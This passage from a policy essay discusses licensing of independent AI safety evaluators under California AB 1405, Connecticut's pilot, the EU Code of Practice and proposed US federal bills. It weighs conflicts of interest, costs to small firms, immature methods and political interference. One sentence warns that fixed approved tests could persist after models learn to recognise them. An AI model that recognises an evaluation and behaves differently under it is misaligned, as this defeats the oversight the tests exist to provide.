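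AB 1405 has stricter rules for individual auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell a "covered" audit, meaning one that assesses the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from seeking or negotiating a job with a client during the audit. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic could not have worked on a covered audit. Someone who left the client less than 12 months ago may take part only if their old job did not involve significant work on the subject of the audit. A rule close to this would have suited the chemist who left a developer six months earlier. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would also have kept auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit.

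Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors must not punish employees who do so. The agency can revoke an auditor's registration after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

The main gap is probably the definition of a covered audit. It might exclude a test of whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon, unless a state law made that test necessary. An evaluator removed from the registry might then still be able to do much of the most important work.

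#### Connecticut and the European Union

In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot scheme that lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot will last four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. AI companies may volunteer to have products checked against the state's safety goals. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, says companies that pass get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" if someone sues them. That makes a favourable verdict more useful to a company than it is in California, so Connecticut has more reason to inspect its verifiers' work. A university institute will evaluate the pilot, which may produce the first direct evidence on licensing AI evaluators.

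Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable because there are few evaluators, but it gives developers a reason to search less thoroughly.

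The AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the European Commission published in October 2026, describes a workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the office's proposal. The office wants evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. California's criteria for IVOs also prohibit financial relationships that affect an IVO's judgement, but they expressly permit market-rate fees. A European score would not be a licence, and the AI Office could not ban an evaluator that scored low. But the office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, so a developer would take a risk by relying on an evaluator that the office distrusted.

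#### The White House Accord and the federal bills

Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling what they should check at a minimum. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that picked a weak auditor would face criticism but no legal penalty.

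Two federal proposals would go further. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, IVOs licensed by CAISI would audit frontier models twice a year. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, and override some state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing among evaluators, has circulated a draft under which evaluators would need no licence, as The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026).

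The immunity in the Great American AI Act would protect a small evaluator from a developer's lawsuit, but it might also shield a careless evaluator from lawsuits by people harmed by a model it had approved. French women could sue TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer of their defective breast implants. A narrower immunity that covered only claims by the assessed developer would keep most of the benefit.

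### Would licensing favour a few large firms?

Licensing costs money, and large firms can afford it more easily. AB 1405 lets California charge registered auditors yearly fees to cover up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If the registry cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors split that equally, each would pay $100,000. A big accounting firm would hardly notice the expense, but a five-person nonprofit might decide not to register.

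Auditing offers some evidence about which firms leave when oversight tightens. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. These auditors had done worse in reviews and inspections than those who stayed, and their former clients received more warnings of possible failure from the auditors who replaced them. Losing small firms therefore improved auditing on average. But some of the best AI evaluators are small, and losing two of them could leave nobody to run a test.

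Illinois has a better way to pay for this, with its agency charging large developers for the cost of running the Act. California could do the same and charge small auditors almost nothing. A licence could also cover just one kind of test, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, so a group of four biologists would not need to prove it understood computer security.

### Are the methods ready?

Industry groups objected to the state laws partly because AI evaluation lacks settled methods. Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told Illinois legislators that the bill would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for similar reasons and warned that a registry without clear standards would cause distrust.

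They have a point about the science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the first guidance for third-party evaluators from the government institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and it largely leaves agents to other guidance. These are among the tests that governments most want evaluators to run. A law that required licensed evaluators to follow today's approved methods could make them keep using a test after models had learned to recognise it.

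A licensing body can check whether an evaluator hid a shareholding, kept its logs or reported its failed attempts even before evaluation methods are settled. It could begin with rules on these matters and add technical requirements as the methods improve. Ohio's bill would let the state revoke a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete, which would at least encourage evaluators to update them. Licensing rules would also need to let evaluators try new tests alongside the approved ones.

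Delaying licensing also has drawbacks. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 without licensing the auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as a scheme too narrow to change much. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 people involved, found that the law did not clearly define an independent auditor, so auditors and their clients worked out a definition themselves. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the rest may not have used such tools, but nobody can tell because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies. Illinois avoids part of this problem by setting thresholds for revenue and computing power.

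### Who oversees the licensing body?

A licensing body can come under the influence of the industry, the evaluators or the government. The KPMG case shows how this can happen. According to the SEC, one of the people who leaked the inspection lists was a PCAOB employee hoping for a job at KPMG. AI licensing staff will face the same temptation, since both developers and evaluators will want to hire people who know what inspectors look for. Requiring staff to wait a year before joining an organisation they had inspected would help, although California's employment contract law might make this hard to enforce there.

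SB 813 also requires California's agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. As at USP, the agency may need the engineers' knowledge, but it should not let them decide the final wording of the independence criteria. The law does not set the number of seats for engineers or safety experts.

CAISI would have a different conflict of interest if Congress made it the licensing body, because it tests models itself and drafts methods with industry's help. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a licensing body should not conduct evaluations. If CAISI had declared a model safe and an IVO then found a serious flaw, CAISI would be deciding whether to renew the licence of the organisation that had exposed its mistake. Congress could put licensing in a separate office with its own director.

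Political interference may be a bigger problem than interference by developers. Some White House officials already distrust the leading evaluators. An administration that shared this view could refuse them licences, and the next administration could refuse licences to their replacements. Even the PCAOB, which is legally a private nonprofit, has faced political interference. The SEC appoints its board and can remove members. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, a few months after a new president took office, and the next chair left in July 2025 at the request of a new SEC chair.

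No structure can rule this out, but some make it harder. The law could list the grounds for refusing a licence, which would include a shareholding or a fabricated result but not an evaluator's beliefs about AI. It could also require written reasons for a refusal and let a court review them. The licensing board's members could have fixed terms that do not all end under the same president.

Several licensing bodies would also stop one administration from excluding an evaluator everywhere. Connecticut's review of its pilot will consider whether states should recognise one another's approvals. But if a licence from any state were valid in all of them, evaluators could apply to the most lenient state, much as device makers could do with notified bodies in Europe. States could reduce this risk by inspecting one another's evaluators, as European countries began to do after PIP, and by refusing to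 recognise approvals from any state that would not share its inspection reports.
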